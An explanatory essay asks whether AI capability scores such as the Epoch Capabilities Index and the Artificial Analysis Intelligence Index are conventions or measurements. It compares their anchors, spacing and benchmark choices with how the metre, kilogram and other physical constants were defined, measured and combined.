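# Are AI Capability Scores Conventions or Measurements?

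## Background: scores, scales and what a convention is

AI developers and independent evaluators score AI models, and some of them try to place every model on a single scale of general ability. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's model GPT-5 scores 150 on the public index but 2.65 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper that explains the method.

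Nothing about GPT-5 accounts for the gap. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, traces it to a change in how Epoch set its scale. The paper's authors pinned their numbers to one test, WinoGrande (a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that call for common sense), and gave it a difficulty of zero. For the index, Epoch pinned the numbers to two models, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (The 2.65 belongs to GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, while *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gave the 150 to the medium setting, but that could explain only a sliver of the difference.)

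Epoch could have picked other anchors. It could also have picked other tests, or another curve for turning test results into capabilities, and those choices affect more of the result than the anchors do. In physics, some numbers are agreed and others are discovered. The speed of light is exactly 299,792,458 metres per second because scientists defined the metre that way, but they have to measure the strength of gravity. A capability score seems to mix the two kinds. The question is which parts of the score are agreed, which are discovered, and whether the agreed parts undermine the claim that it measures a property of the model.

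### Benchmarks, capabilities and validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, calls the typical benchmark a "grab-bag of tasks". MMLU, for example, is a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the fraction it answers correctly. Even this simple score involves a choice about where to put zero. A model that guesses blindly among four options will get about 25%, so Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a rescaling in which guessing is worth zero and a raw 62.5% becomes 50%.

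A capability is what a model can do across a range of tasks and conditions, while a score records how it did on one test. A model that gets 90% on a list of school mathematics problems may be worse at solving such problems in general than its score suggests, because the list may have been in its training data. Scores most clearly fail to reflect differences in capability at the bottom and top of a benchmark's range. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. Scores in the middle of the range can also mislead, because developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that its index may overestimate some models for this reason.

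Evaluators cannot measure a capability directly. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists the indirect signs they use instead, including benchmark results, usage logs and user surveys. Statisticians call a quantity like capability a latent variable, meaning one that researchers infer from a pattern of observed scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts latent variables with a person's height, which anyone can measure with a tape measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses the example of English comprehension. A tester gives many people the same yes/no questions, and a statistical model estimates from their answers how hard each question is and how able each person is. This family of models is called item response theory. Epoch's index adapts one of these models,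 with AI models as the test-takers and whole benchmarks as the questions.

A statistical model can fit the answers to a test well even when it is unclear what the questions measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of what the test is meant to measure. If every passage in a reading test is about cricket, the scores will depend partly on who follows cricket, even if they are perfectly repeatable.

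*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives an example from AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports their "time horizons", meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% in the best-known version). METR estimates these horizons on its own suite of tasks, but many readers treat them as a measure of how good AI has become at software development. The validity question is whether the estimates can serve as one.

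Correlations offer one kind of check. Tests of the same capability should agree with one another, which psychologists call convergent validity, and should agree less with tests of something else, which they call discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks, of safety as well as of capability. Plenty of benchmarks arrive without any check at all. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found that more than half relied on a contested definition of the concept under test or on no definition, and that slightly under half came with neither an argument nor evidence for their validity. (The larger figure lumps together two different failings. A contested definition at least gives critics something to contest.)

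### What the numbers on a scale can carry

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members never agreed. Their test case was a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that the disagreement was about the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and said that different rules produce different kinds of scale.

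By this broad standard, every benchmark score is a measurement of something, but not everyone accepts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Norman Campbell thought that merely putting things in order was not enough to count as measurement. Stevens's classification has nonetheless remained in use. It sorts scales by which changes one could make to all the numbers without losing any information.

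The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness, from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond, according to which minerals scratch which. Squaring every number, or applying any other increasing function, would preserve all the information in the scale. This makes the Mohs scale ordinal, meaning that only the order of its numbers carries information. The scale therefore can't show that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 9 to 10, because squaring turns those steps into 3 and 19, and no scratch test favours one version over the other.

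Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts but the zero is arbitrary. Stevens calls the zero of such a scale a matter of "convention or convenience". Equal differences stay equal when the scale is stretched and shifted by *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive. Conversion to Fahrenheit does this with *a* = 9/5 and *b* = 32. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two rises are still equal, at 18 degrees each. The conversion does not preserve ratios, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. Squaring the Celsius temperatures would not preserve even the equal differences, because it gives 100, 400 and 900.

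The kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, the lowest temperature there is, so even a shift would lose something. Only a stretch, *x*′ = *ax*, is harmless. That makes it a ratio scale, an interval scale with a true zero, and on it "twice as much" has a meaning: 300 kelvin is twice 150 kelvin, and stays so in any other unit that people count from the same point. Water at 60 °C, by contrast, is not twice as hot as water at 30 °C. In kelvin the two stand at about 333 and 303, ten per cent apart. (Stevens also recognised a fourth type, the nominal scale, where numbers serve only as names, like those on footballers' shirts. It plays no part in the argument over AI scores.)

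A scale's type depends on what its numbers are taken to measure. A model with 20 right answers has twice as many as a model with 10, so counts of right answers form a ratio scale. But as Lewis observes, getting six out of ten on a maths test does not make somebody 50% better at maths than somebody who gets four. The same marks can be a ratio scale of correct answers but only an ordinal scale of mathematical ability. Stevens thought that most scales used in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, psychologists should not have been averaging scores on them, though doing so often led to fruitful results.

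### Three choices behind a capability score

A convention is a choice that the facts leave open and people settle by agreement. The zero of the Celsius scale is an example. Conventions can have good reasons behind them, and the freezing point of water was a sensible choice because anyone with ice can reproduce it. But someone who put the zero elsewhere would not be wrong about heat. A capability score depends on three groups of choices that might be conventions in this sense.

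One convention is the choice of unit and zero. Ho and colleagues note that adding a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiplying them all by a constant (with a matching correction elsewhere in the equation), doesn't change how well their statistical model fits the benchmark results. They therefore had to choose a zero and a unit themselves. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes how familiar reference points, such as freezing and boiling water, can define a scale. Epoch's index uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as its reference points, so those two models have no margin of error, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Every other model's margin describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

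The choice of anchors changes the scores but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In the paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81, OpenAI's o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Stretching and shifting these values so that Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 gives o3 about 146.7. (The index's own figure for o3 may differ, because Epoch fits the index to more data and by another method.) GPT-5's lead over o3 is one sixth of its lead over Sonnet on both scales. Percentages do change. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Sonnet's on the first scale but only 15% higher on the second, so any statement of the percentage by which GPT-5 is "more capable" depends on the anchors.

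A scale's spacing determines which differences count as equal. Epoch AI holds that a jump from 100 to 110 on the index should in theory be just as "impressive" as a jump from 140 to 150. Someone could accept the index's ranking of every model and still doubt this. By Epoch's account, when the index came out, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that rule, a model at 140 has four times the horizon of a model at 130, and a model at 150 has sixteen times. The two steps are equal in index points, but in hours the second is four times as large as the first. Both scales put the models in the same order, because each is an increasing function of the other. It is still unsettled whether anything about the models makes one spacing the right one.

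The remaining choice is which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. Epoch AI currently includes 59 benchmarks in the index, ranging from chess puzzles and competition mathematics to creative writing and paid freelance projects. It aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and still hard enough to separate the best models, and the statistical fit gives more weight to the most informative ones. A different mix would change the scores. Epoch describes a model that does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a score of 160, but has a general index of 155 because it does less well on the rest. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch promised a way for users who disagreed with its selection to define their own subset of benchmarks.

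Changing the benchmarks in an index can change which model comes first, whereas changing its unit or spacing leaves the ranking the same. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, than their overall capability predicted, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this only weak evidence that Anthropic and Google specialise, but if the pattern is real, adding more coding to an index would favour Claude and adding more images would favour Gemini.

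The unit and the zero of a scale are conventional on every view of measurement. The dispute is over which steps on the scale are equal and which tasks it should cover. Conventionalists hold that people stipulate both, and that no fact about the models could show the stipulation to be wrong. Realists hold that a model has a capability whether or not anyone tests for it, so a score may detect it well, badly or not at all. Others hold that theory and evidence together fix what a score measures, so a choice that began as a convention can gain or lose support as different measures agree or disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, milder forms of conventionalism are compatible with realism, which conflicts only with the stronger claim that no fact decides between measuring procedures that differ in non-trivial ways.

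## What is agreed and what is found in a physical constant

For a decade before 1983, laboratories had measured the same speed of light to within about a metre per second. Physicists then agreed to treat that value as exact and used it to define the metre. They redefined the kilogram in a similar way in 2019. Both agreements set the size of a unit without changing any property of light or matter.

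### How a measured constant becomes exact

The speed of a wave is its frequency multiplied by its wavelength. In 1972 a group at the US National Bureau of Standards measured both for an infrared laser and multiplied them to get the speed of light. *The Continuity of the Meter* (Jennings, Drullinger and colleagues, 1987) traces the remaining uncertainty to the metre. Since 1960 the official metre had been defined by the wavelength of orange light from krypton-86, which laboratories could reproduce only to about four parts in a billion. This left the speed of light uncertain by about 1.2 metres per second, however good the laser was.

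The General Conference on Weights and Measures, or CGPM from its French name, has final authority over the metric system. The CGPM (1975) recommended a value of 299,792,458 metres per second for the speed of light because the laser measurements agreed so closely. The four measurements after the 1972 one averaged 299,792,458.1. Jennings and colleagues then used visible red light and got 299,792,458.6, which was still within the margin of error set by the krypton standard for the metre.

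The CGPM (1983) defined the metre as the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. From then on, nobody could measure the speed of light in metres per second, since any attempt would only check the experimenter's metre. The krypton wavelength, which was exact under the previous definition, now has to be measured. To measure length accurately, laboratories now measure a laser's frequency and divide the speed of light by it to get the wavelength.

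The International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris looks after the SI, the modern metric system. An equation in BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions about the revision of the SI* (2019) separates the number from the speed:

*c* = {*c*} × [*c*]

Here {*c*} is a number and [*c*] is a unit. Their product is the speed of light, so a larger number requires a smaller unit. If the CGPM had rounded the number to 300,000,000, the metre would have shrunk by about 0.07%, and an existing 100-metre running track would measure 100.07 metres. Light would still cover it in the same time. The CGPM kept 299,792,458 so that existing lengths would not change, and it mentioned the benefit to astronomy and geodesy.

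The Planck constant, *h*, is the ratio of a photon's energy to its frequency. It was brought into the definition of the kilogram to replace a physical object, a platinum–iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris. The cylinder's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, so if it had lost metal, the official mass of everything else would have increased. (The two anchor models on Epoch's index likewise have no margin of error because their scores are fixed by definition.) In 2014, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures found that its working copies had lost mass and that the kilogram it had been passing on to other laboratories was off by 35 micrograms.

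Mohr and Taylor (2001), in *Adjusting the Values of the Fundamental Constants*, describe an instrument that connects the kilogram to *h*, now known as the Kibble balance. Experimenters run a current through a coil in a magnetic field and measure how much current it takes to hold up a standard mass. They then move the coil through the field and record the voltage that this produces, which tells them how strong the field is. The two steps together equate mechanical power with electrical power:

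*mgv* = *IU*

The left side of the equation has the mass, the local acceleration of gravity and the speed of the coil, and the right side has the current and the voltage. Two quantum effects allow physicists to express the electrical side in terms of *h*, so they can use a known mass to find *h* or a known *h* to find the mass. A second method finds *h* by counting the atoms in a polished sphere of silicon, using X-rays to measure the spacing between them.

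The committee in charge of mass standards set conditions in advance for fixing *h*. At least three independent experiments, covering both methods, had to give consistent values with uncertainties of no more than 5 parts in 100 million, and at least one had to reach 2 parts in 100 million. The eight results available by the July 2017 deadline did not quite agree. A Kibble balance in the United States and an international silicon project differed by 7.1 parts in 100 million, or 71 micrograms on a one-kilogram weight, which was four times their combined standard uncertainty.

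CODATA, an international committee on scientific data whose task group recommends values for the constants, had to reconcile the results. The group multiplied all eight uncertainties by 1.7, which made the results consistent, and enough of them still met the committee's limits. The group used some judgement in deciding how much disagreement to accept, but it could not choose the results themselves. If the two methods had differed by one per cent, no resolution could have made a kilogram from a balance match a kilogram from a sphere. Even after the redefinition, BIPM explains, national laboratories have to use a consensus value for the kilogram until their own results agree more closely.

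The definition that took effect on 20 May 2019 gives *h* the exact value 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. This moved an uncertainty of one part in 100 million from *h* to the mass of the cylinder, which had been exactly one kilogram by definition and was now uncertain by 10 micrograms. According to BIPM, a later experiment that seemed to contradict the chosen value would show that the cylinder's mass is not exactly one kilogram. The masses of atoms would be unaffected.

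Other units went through the same exchange:

| Unit | Year of change | Exact before, measured since | Measured before, exact since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | 1983 | Wavelength of a krypton-86 line | Speed of light |
| Kilogram | 2019 | Mass of the platinum–iridium cylinder | Planck constant |
| Ampere | 2019 | Magnetic constant | Elementary charge |
| Kelvin | 2019 | Temperature at which ice, water and vapour coexist | Boltzmann constant |
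| Mole | 2019 | Molar mass of carbon-12 | Avogadro constant |

### Constants that physicists still measure

Newton's constant of gravitation, *G*, sets the strength of the attraction between two masses. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) lists its value as (6.67430 ± 0.00015) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². The uncertainty is about 22 parts in a million, roughly 2,000 times larger than that of Planck's constant, *h*, just before its value was fixed by definition.

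Individual experiments disagree by much more than this. In April 2026, NIST announced the outcome of a ten-year effort to understand one of the disagreements. Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, took an apparatus that had already been used to measure *G* near Paris, modified it in several ways and repeated the measurement. Their result was between two and three parts in 10,000 lower than the Paris value, a difference of about ten times the uncertainty of the recommended value.

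Physicists could remove the uncertainty from *G* by giving it an exact value and defining the kilogram to fit. They would then have to go back to measuring *h*, and every mass in kilograms would take on the uncertainty now in *G*, about 22 milligrams per kilogram. Physicists can choose which constants to make exact for convenience, but making one exact still leaves something else to measure.

Choosing units cannot fix the value of the fine-structure constant, α, which expresses the strength of the electromagnetic force. It equals μ₀*ce*²/2*h*, where *e* is the elementary charge and μ₀ the magnetic constant. The units cancel, so α is dimensionless and is about 1/137.036 whether people measure in metres or feet. In 2019 *e* and *h* became exact, but α did not because, as BIPM points out, μ₀ stopped being exact at the same time.

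Mohr and colleagues get their most accurate values of α from two kinds of experiment. One compares the electron's magnetism with a prediction from quantum theory, and the other measures how an atom recoils when it absorbs or emits light. A committee couldn't change α to 1/140 by choosing different units.

### Values that are simply agreed

Some values in tables of physical constants are set by agreement, so an experiment cannot correct them. An international decision in 1901 set standard gravity at 9.80665 metres per second squared. The actual acceleration of a falling object ranges from about 9.78 at the equator to 9.83 at the poles. A physicist who measures 9.81 in London has not refuted the standard value, because it is a reference for converting between units rather than a measurement of gravity at a particular place.

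The electrical values adopted in 1990 were also conventions, but they could be inaccurate. Quantum effects allowed laboratories to reproduce voltages and resistances more consistently than they could relate them to the official volt and ohm. Laboratories therefore agreed on fixed values for two constants, the Josephson constant and the von Klitzing constant, and used a set of electrical units based on them alongside the SI. But both constants also had values in SI units, which experiments could estimate, and the agreed values turned out to be slightly off. When laboratories gave them up in 2019, voltage readings shifted by 0.1 parts per million and resistance readings by 0.02 parts per million, according to BIPM.

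Luminous efficacy is one of the seven constants that define the SI, alongside *c* and *h*. Its value is 683 lumens per watt for green light with a frequency of 540 × 10¹² hertz. It looks out of place among the constants because lumens measure light as people see it. A watt of deep red light looks much dimmer than a watt of green, so engineers multiply the power at each wavelength by the eye's sensitivity at that wavelength. At 650 nanometres the sensitivity is about a tenth of its peak, so a watt of red light counts as about 73 lumens.

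The sensitivity curve in this calculation describes a "standard observer" rather than a real person. The International Commission on Illumination adopted it in 1924, using experiments on groups of observers. Later researchers found that the curve understates how well people see blue light, but lighting engineers still use it. A different group would have produced a different curve because, for example, the lenses of older people let through less blue light. The choice of curve matters more than the choice of the number 683. Doubling 683 would double the lumens of every lamp, whereas a different curve could change which of two lamps is rated brighter, much as a different set of benchmarks can change which AI model ranks first.

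### How physicists combine results that disagree

The simplest way to combine several laboratories' measurements of the same constant is a weighted average, in which each result has a weight proportional to 1/*u*², where *u* is its uncertainty. If one laboratory gets 10 ± 1 and another gets 12 ± 2, the first result counts four times as much as the second, and the average is 10.4 ± 0.9.

CODATA has a harder problem, because the constants depend on one another. The best value for the mass of the electron, as Mohr and Taylor explain, came from combining the speed of light, the Planck constant, the fine-structure constant and a constant from the spectrum of hydrogen. The task group therefore adjusts a whole set of constants at once. For any trial set of values, theory predicts what each experiment should have found. The group looks for the set that makes the following sum as small as possible:

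Σ (measured − predicted)² / *u*²

This is the method of least squares (in practice with extra terms for experiments whose errors are related). It also helps detect mistakes, because if even the best set of values predicts some results badly, an experiment or a theory is probably wrong.

The American physicist Raymond Birge published the first general adjustment in 1929. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, discusses two of his cases. For the speed of light, Birge had three results: 299,796 ± 4, 299,790 ± 10 and 299,700 ± 30 kilometres per second. He dropped the third because he distrusted the theory behind it, and the modern value of 299,792 suggests he was right. For the Planck constant, he took the weighted average of results from six methods that agreed well. The average was more than one per cent too low, about ten times the error he had allowed for. All six methods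 relied on the accepted value for the charge of the electron, which was too low, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among methods with no shared input would have been.

At a conference in 1970, the astrophysicist Peter Bender complained that throwing out awkward results made the published uncertainties too small. When two results clash, either may be wrong, or both uncertainties may be too small. Bender wanted the adjusters to give each explanation a probability and average over them. This would make the uncertainties larger, so the true value would fall outside the published range less often.

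Barry Taylor, who had recently carried out an adjustment with two colleagues, called this kind of widening "an admission of defeat". Wide margins may hide a conflict between experiments that narrow ones would reveal, and such a conflict can lead physicists to a hidden error or a fault in their theories. On this view, a recommended value is a research tool, and users have to accept some risk that it will turn out wrong.

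Grégis describes this as a choice between safety and precision, and sees much merit in Taylor's side. Scientists can't check a margin against the true value of a constant, because that value is what they are trying to find. They can track down errors one at a time, so Grégis treats accuracy as something a community achieves gradually. Mohr and colleagues report a recent example, in which a new atom-recoil experiment uncovered effects that an earlier version had missed and shifted the result by more than twice the old uncertainty. Gradual correction is little help to someone testing drinking water for poison, though, and Grégis accepts that such users may need a safe margin now.

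CODATA has not always sided with Taylor. In 1998, after a credible new experiment conflicted with the recommended value of *G*, the task group kept the value and raised its uncertainty about twelvefold. For the 2022 adjustment, Mohr and colleagues averaged 16 measurements of *G* and multiplied all their uncertainties by 3.9, which increased the uncertainty of the average without changing the average itself. They also left out one class of measurements of the proton's radius, partly because physicists could not agree on how to analyse the data.

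### Averages that estimate and averages that define

Averaging 16 measurements of *G* makes sense because all 16 experiments measured the same quantity. If two results differ by more than their margins of error allow, someone has made a mistake or claimed too narrow a margin. The average gives more weight to more precise measurements, and one perfect measurement would make the rest unnecessary.

A consumer price index is also an average, but it combines different quantities rather than repeated measurements of one. Bread may go up by 5% while petrol goes down by 3%, and neither figure is a mistake. Each item is weighted by how much households spend on it, and nobody could work out the price of petrol from a perfect record of bread prices. More measurements of *G* should bring the average closer to *G*, whereas adding restaurant meals to a price index changes what the index measures. The standard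 observer curve resembles both kinds of average. It estimates how well a population sees, and testing more observers could improve that estimate. But it is also part of the definition of the lumen, and there it works like a price index, since two people with different eyes may both be seeing correctly.

A capability index could be an estimate of one quantity, like a physical constant, or a summary of chosen items, like a price index. Epoch's statistical fit gives more weight to the more informative benchmarks, much as CODATA gives more weight to the more precise experiments, which is reasonable if the benchmarks all reflect one quantity. But Epoch also picks benchmarks partly for their economic value, which is closer to how a statistician would choose goods for a price index. If a model did much better on coding than on images, the difference would need explaining if the index estimates one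 quantity, but if it is like a price index, the difference would be no more surprising than petrol being cheap while bread is expensive.

### How far the conventions reach

Everyone accepts that the number 299,792,458, the speed of light in metres per second, is a human choice, but physicists and philosophers disagree about how much else is. BIPM treats the speed of light as a constant of nature and only its number as our choice. Duff (2014) argues that all constants with units, such as *c*, *h* and *G*, are "merely human constructs" and that only dimensionless constants are fundamental. The Standard Model of particle physics has 19 of these, and observers can agree on their values whatever clocks and rulers they use. When Duff, Okun and Veneziano (2001) debated how many constants with units are fundamental, Okun said three, Veneziano at most two and Duff none.

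The dimensions of a quantity, such as length or time, may also be conventional. The philosopher Jacobs, who argues that dimensions are real, gives the example of measuring length in seconds, where one second of length is the distance light travels in one second. The equations of physics still hold, and no experiment favours the usual system. A conventionalist concludes that we can only ask which system is simpler or more useful.

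Bennett and Miller (2023), in *The Conventionality of Real-Valued Quantities*, apply this kind of argument to the numbers themselves. They begin with two things that people can do with rods, which are to compare their lengths and to lay them end to end. A way of assigning numbers to rods works if longer rods always get larger numbers and if the number for two rods end to end is the sum of their separate numbers. Even the addition is optional, because one could instead assign numbers that multiply when the rods lie end to end. (Ernst Mach held that the numbers on a thermometer are conventional too.)

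Physicists normally use the real numbers, which include √2 and π. Bennett and Miller prove that the rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers, work equally well if any two lengths are commensurable, meaning that both are whole multiples of some shorter length. Lengths of 3/4 and 2/3 of a metre are commensurable because they are nine and eight times 1/12 of a metre. Lengths of 1 metre and √2 metres are not, because no shorter length fits into both a whole number of times.

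Philosophers run into a contradiction when they require every number in the system to stand for a possible length. This requirement implies that some lengths are incommensurable if the system is the real numbers, and that none are if it is the rational numbers. Each conclusion is supported only by the choice of number system. Bennett and Miller infer that physicists' use of real numbers for lengths cannot teach us the fine structure of length. They do not infer that length is unreal or that its structure is up to us. A realist can hold that lengths have a definite order and add up in a definite way, and leave it to experiment whether any two are commensurable.

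## How AI capability scores are built

Evaluators have five main ways of turning results, such as which tasks a model completes or whose work a judge prefers, into a number. They have to start from such results because nobody can join two AI models to get one with the sum of their capabilities, the way people can add two rods' lengths by laying them end to end.

### Accuracy

The simplest score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly:

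accuracy = correct answers / questions

HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very hard questions, refined from an older test, Humanity's Last Exam. A model answers each question once in its own words, and a second language model checks whether the answer matches the correct one. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, ran the test in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 64%.

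Accuracy counts easy and hard questions equally, so a model's score depends on the mix of questions. Half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning and half tests knowledge. Claude got 58% of the knowledge questions right and GPT-6 Astra got 50%, but both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, so they would have tied if the test had included only reasoning questions.

Dropping easy questions widens the gaps between models' scores. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra gets 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 61%. If both models also solved the other 30, their scores on the full set would be 84% and about 78%, and GPT-6 Astra's lead would shrink from 11 points to 6.

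Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. GDP.pdf sets 100 tasks about long professional documents, with about 13 criteria for each, and a model gets credit for an attempt only if it meets all of them. Under this rule, a model with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass only about a quarter of its attempts. The best score in October was 33%. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, gives a model partial credit for the objectives it completes, but no credit for a task if it breaks any of the rules about what it must leave alone.

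On multiple-choice tests, evaluators can correct for guessing:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its accuracy will then be about *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, and solving for *k* gives the formula. The correction depends on the number of options per question. Artificial Analysis runs Global-MMLU-Lite, which has four options per question, and MMMU Pro, which has ten. An accuracy of 55% would become 40% on the first and 50% on the second.

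Test-takers can often rule out some options without knowing the answer. A model that always rules out two of the four options and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. The formula turns this into 33%, as though the model could answer a third of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest. A model that does worse than chance gets a negative score.

Evaluators can also put human performance at the top of the scale instead of a perfect score:

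rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (human accuracy − chance)

If random guessing gets 25% of answers right and people get 85%, a model that gets 70% scores 0.75. If the evaluator recruits more skilled people, who get 95%, the same model scores 0.64. A model that does better than the people scores more than 1.

Within one test, both rescalings only shift and stretch the scores, like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They matter more when someone averages several tests. Correcting a four-option test for chance turns each point of accuracy into one and a third points, which gives that test a third more influence on the average.

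### Weighted composites

A composite index is a weighted average of scores on several tests:

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here each *s* is a score on one test, each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now in version 5, combines nine tests and multiplies the result by 100:

| Category | Test | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
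| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Parts of business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several office applications | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% |
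| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard questions in many subjects | 10% |

Claude Opus 5.5 led the index in October with 58 points. It scored 46% on FrontierCode, 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 61% on CritPt and 68% on HLE-Diamond. These four tests make up half of the index's weight and contributed 28.65 of its 58 points. By November, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first out of 74 with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

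Both scores are for the models' maximum effort setting, which lets them use the most computation on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores only 35 points at low effort, for about a tenth of the cost. Reporting a single score for a model therefore means choosing an effort setting as well as a set of tests.

The weights set how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another. Two extra percentage points on FrontierCode add 0.3 points to the index, as do three on HLE-Diamond. No measurement determines what that ratio should be. Artificial Analysis gives each of the four categories in its general index a quarter of the weight, but in its indexes for particular professions, it weights the same kind of results by how often each capability comes up in real work in the field. Its index for finance and accounting gives AA-Briefcase 30% and business knowledge from AA-Omniscience 25%, while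 the general index gives each of these tests 15%.

The tests in an index change too, mainly because models become too good for them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. The firm had been delaying updates to keep the index stable while developers released major models. Version 5, released in October, removed three more tests.

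A new version of an index can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese listing of the index's results, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 61 and GPT-5.5 at 60 on version 4.0 in May. In June, Artificial Analysis scored them at 56 and 55 on version 4.1, so both lost five points and the gap between them stayed at one. The move to version 5 also changed the gaps between models. The best model from a developer that publishes its models' weights, or plans to, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12.

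### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Some work has no list of correct answers. If two models each write a market analysis, a judge can more easily decide which analysis is better than give each a percentage score. Ratings like those used in chess turn many such comparisons into one scale.

The underlying equation is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

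P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If model A has a strength of 3 and model B has a strength of 1, A should win three out of four comparisons. The evaluator collects the results of many comparisons and looks for the strengths that make those results most probable. This method can rate two models that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Elo ratings put the strengths on a logarithmic scale. If *d* is A's rating minus B's, then

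P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 800 means a hundred to one, or 99%. Equal increases in the lead multiply the odds by the same factor, but the first 400 points add 41 percentage points to the chance of winning and the next 400 add only 8.

Only the difference *d* appears in the equation, so the results don't determine the zero point. Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change the predictions. Evaluators set the zero point by choosing a rating for one model. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000, and on another of its tests, GDPval-AA, it sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 1,600. Ratings on the two tests are not comparable. The figure of 400 is also a convention, inherited from chess.

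Predictions based on the spacing between ratings can fail. If A beats B at odds of three to one, and B beats C at two to one, A should beat C at six to one. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of ratings can reproduce the results.

AA-3D tests models on 55 tasks in which they build interactive three-dimensional scenes. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,271 points (95% confidence interval 1,246 to 1,297), Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204 (1,176 to 1,232), and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,202. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable's 67-point lead over Sonnet means that a judge should prefer Fable's scene only about 60% of the time.

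The AA-Briefcase score takes more steps to build. The benchmark has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, and models submit files such as reports and spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis combines three ratings into the score. Two come from language models that compare pairs of submissions, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. The third comes from pass-or-fail checks on each submission, which the firm converts into wins and losses in simulated matches. For the comparisons, the firm uses three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit bias towards a judge's own model family.

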